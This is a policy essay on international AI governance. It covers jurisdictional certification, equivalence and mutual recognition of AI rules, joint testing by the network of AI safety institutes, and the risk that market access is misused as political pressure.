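### Certifying a whole jurisdiction

A state that offers market access in return for good rules only has to decide whether its partner's rules are good enough for products that cross the border. It does not need the partner to make the same promise. If the rules stop being good enough, the state can withdraw access, which is less dangerous than abandoning its own safety rules. Americans in Tingley and Tomz's survey on climate policy preferred trade penalties to retaliation in kind.

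Robert Trager and colleagues developed the idea for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how states regulate civilian AI, then examine each state's rules and how well it enforces them. It would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies or models, and national regulators would continue to supervise companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export important inputs, such as specialised chips, to those jurisdictions. The proposal leaves out military AI, partly because states would be reluctant to let outsiders examine it.

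Aviation works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign country's aviation authority meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. If the authority does not, that country's airlines cannot start new services to the United States, even if an individual airline is safe. The agency downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its regulator. The penalty was large enough to matter, but it did not cut the country off, because Mexican airlines kept their existing routes in the meantime.

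AI has no equivalent of the aviation standards that governments have developed since the 1940s. Under the proposal, governments would have to agree on a common minimum, so their commitments would not be entirely self-chosen. But each state could meet the minimum through its own laws and go further if it wanted.

### Equivalence without identical rules

States can also judge one another without a central organisation, in two main ways. Under mutual recognition of testing, a country accepts a certificate from a foreign laboratory that has tested the product against the importing country's rules. The EU AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk AI systems in this way if their country has an agreement with the EU. Under equivalence, a country accepts the foreign rules themselves because they achieve much the same purpose as its own.

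The EU's decisions on other countries' data protection are a well-developed example of equivalence. Companies may send personal data from the EU to another country without extra safeguards if the European Commission has decided that the country protects personal data adequately. The Commission examines the country's laws, its courts, its data regulator and the power of its police and intelligence agencies to read the data. The EU's data protection authorities give an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

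In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the other country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it need not use the same means. This requires judging results, which is harder for AI commitments than for data protection, where the EU has a detailed law of its own and can check whether people would have comparable rights abroad. Even so, the EU and Japan spent about two years on talks before they recognised each other's systems in January 2019, and Japan had to add special rules for European data. AI rules that officials assessed at the start of such talks could be out of date by the end.

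The Court can also strike these decisions down. It did so with the first arrangement with the United States in 2015 and the second in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. A third has applied since 2023. Both successful challenges came from Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. When individuals can challenge an equivalence decision in court, it is harder for politicians to keep it in place as a favour, but companies that depend on it face uncertainty.

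The invented States A and B show how equivalence might work for AI. State A requires outside tests above a compute threshold, while State B lets developers run their own tests above a capability threshold. Suppose State B's companies want to sell in State A. Two of their three released models exceed State A's compute threshold but have short time horizons, so State B has not required tests for them. State A could demand its own tests for those two. The developer of the third model has already tested it, so State A would have to decide whether to accept that test without an outside body's involvement.

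Recognition can therefore be partial or one-way, and State A never has to decide which country is making the greater effort. But State A has no influence over a model that a foreign company uses only internally, because the company is not asking to sell it. State A would also struggle to keep out a model with public weights, which anyone can download. Market access works best as leverage over commercial products, and some of the worst risks may come from models that never reach a foreign market.

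### What the network of institutes has tested

Recognition requires some confidence that two institutes would reach similar results. Governments began building that confidence in 2024, when they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. The network later replaced "safety" in its name with measurement and evaluation, and the Paris Declaration on AI uses the new name.

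Members presented their first joint exercise in November 2024. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights. American, British and Singaporean testers led the work on general knowledge, answers in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when summarising a text. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results, even for the same model.

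Singapore and Japan led a second exercise in 2025 that tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The participants translated several thousand prompts that invited harmful answers, such as help with a crime. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Automated graders also disagreed with human ones often enough that the testers recommended keeping people involved in grading. An institute that tested only in English with an automated grader could therefore give a model a better result than a partner that also tested in other languages and had people check the grades.

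A third exercise that year examined AI agents, which take actions with software instead of just answering questions. One part looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other at cyberattacks. An agent's success depended partly on settings such as the number of attempts it was allowed, much as GPT-6 Astra's success depended partly on the choice of harness. The testers also had to read the records of what agents did, because an agent that failed a task could have been safe, incompetent or stuck on a technical fault.

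These exercises have made tests more comparable mainly by showing where they differ. The network has no certificate that one member issues and another must accept. The American and British institutes came closer to sharing a test in late 2024, when they jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This let them discuss the same results, but neither government promised to rely on the other's conclusions.

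As a modest next step, members could recognise one kind of test, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks. They would agree on the harness, the budget and the languages, and occasionally have a second institute repeat the test without seeing the first result. If the results often differed, members would find out before any market depended on them.

### What states without frontier developers could offer

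Most states have no frontier company to restrain, so they cannot match another state's promise to test or pause models. But they can offer other things that frontier states want. A government could promise to buy AI services only from developers whose models an outside body has tested. A large developer would not worry much about losing one small market, but it might worry about losing a group of countries with the same rule, especially if the group included the EU.

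Some also control important parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. These governments could allow exports only to buyers that follow safety rules, although the United States would probably object if the rules applied to its own companies as well as China's.

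Testing and information are easier to offer. Singapore's role in the joint exercises shows that a country can lead work on testing without being home to a major AI developer. Kenya could contribute testers who notice dangerous answers in Kiswahili that a British team would miss. Any country can promise to report AI incidents on its territory, including those the developer has not noticed or would rather not disclose. States that neither Washington nor Beijing regards as a rival could also provide reviewers or host inspections.

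In return, these states would reasonably expect early warnings, test results and a say in the standards. If they received only permission to keep buying models, they would be doing much of the work for an arrangement that others controlled.

### Access as a tool of pressure

The objection to tying access to safety rules is that powerful states will use this to pursue unrelated goals. A government could refuse to certify a country because it buys chips from a rival or taxes American technology companies, and describe the refusal as a safety decision. Poorer countries would be especially exposed because they might lack the staff to pass an assessment even if they had no dangerous AI. Some have had a similar problem with the international rules on money laundering.

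The state that sets the rules can also come under pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A small country that closed its market to an untested American model might face the same threat. It would also lose the use of the model, which could hurt its own businesses more than it hurt the developer.

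American chip controls put pressure on China without making a reciprocal offer. Bessent defended the US lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models, but the administration has not said that China could regain access to chips by adopting particular safety rules. The controls therefore give China no reason to change its safety rules. If Washington offered to relax some restrictions once independent testers had examined China's most capable models, Beijing would at least know what it could gain. But American officials also want the lead for military and commercial reasons, so they may not be willing to give it up for any safety measure.

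Governments could limit the abuse by publishing their criteria in advance, giving reasons for each decision, and allowing a country time to correct its failings before it loses access. World Trade Organization rules on services already contain some similar safeguards. A member that recognises one country's standards must give others a fair chance to show that theirs deserve recognition too, and may not use recognition to discriminate. But the same rules let a state take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. Both the United States and China increasingly treat advanced AI as a security matter.
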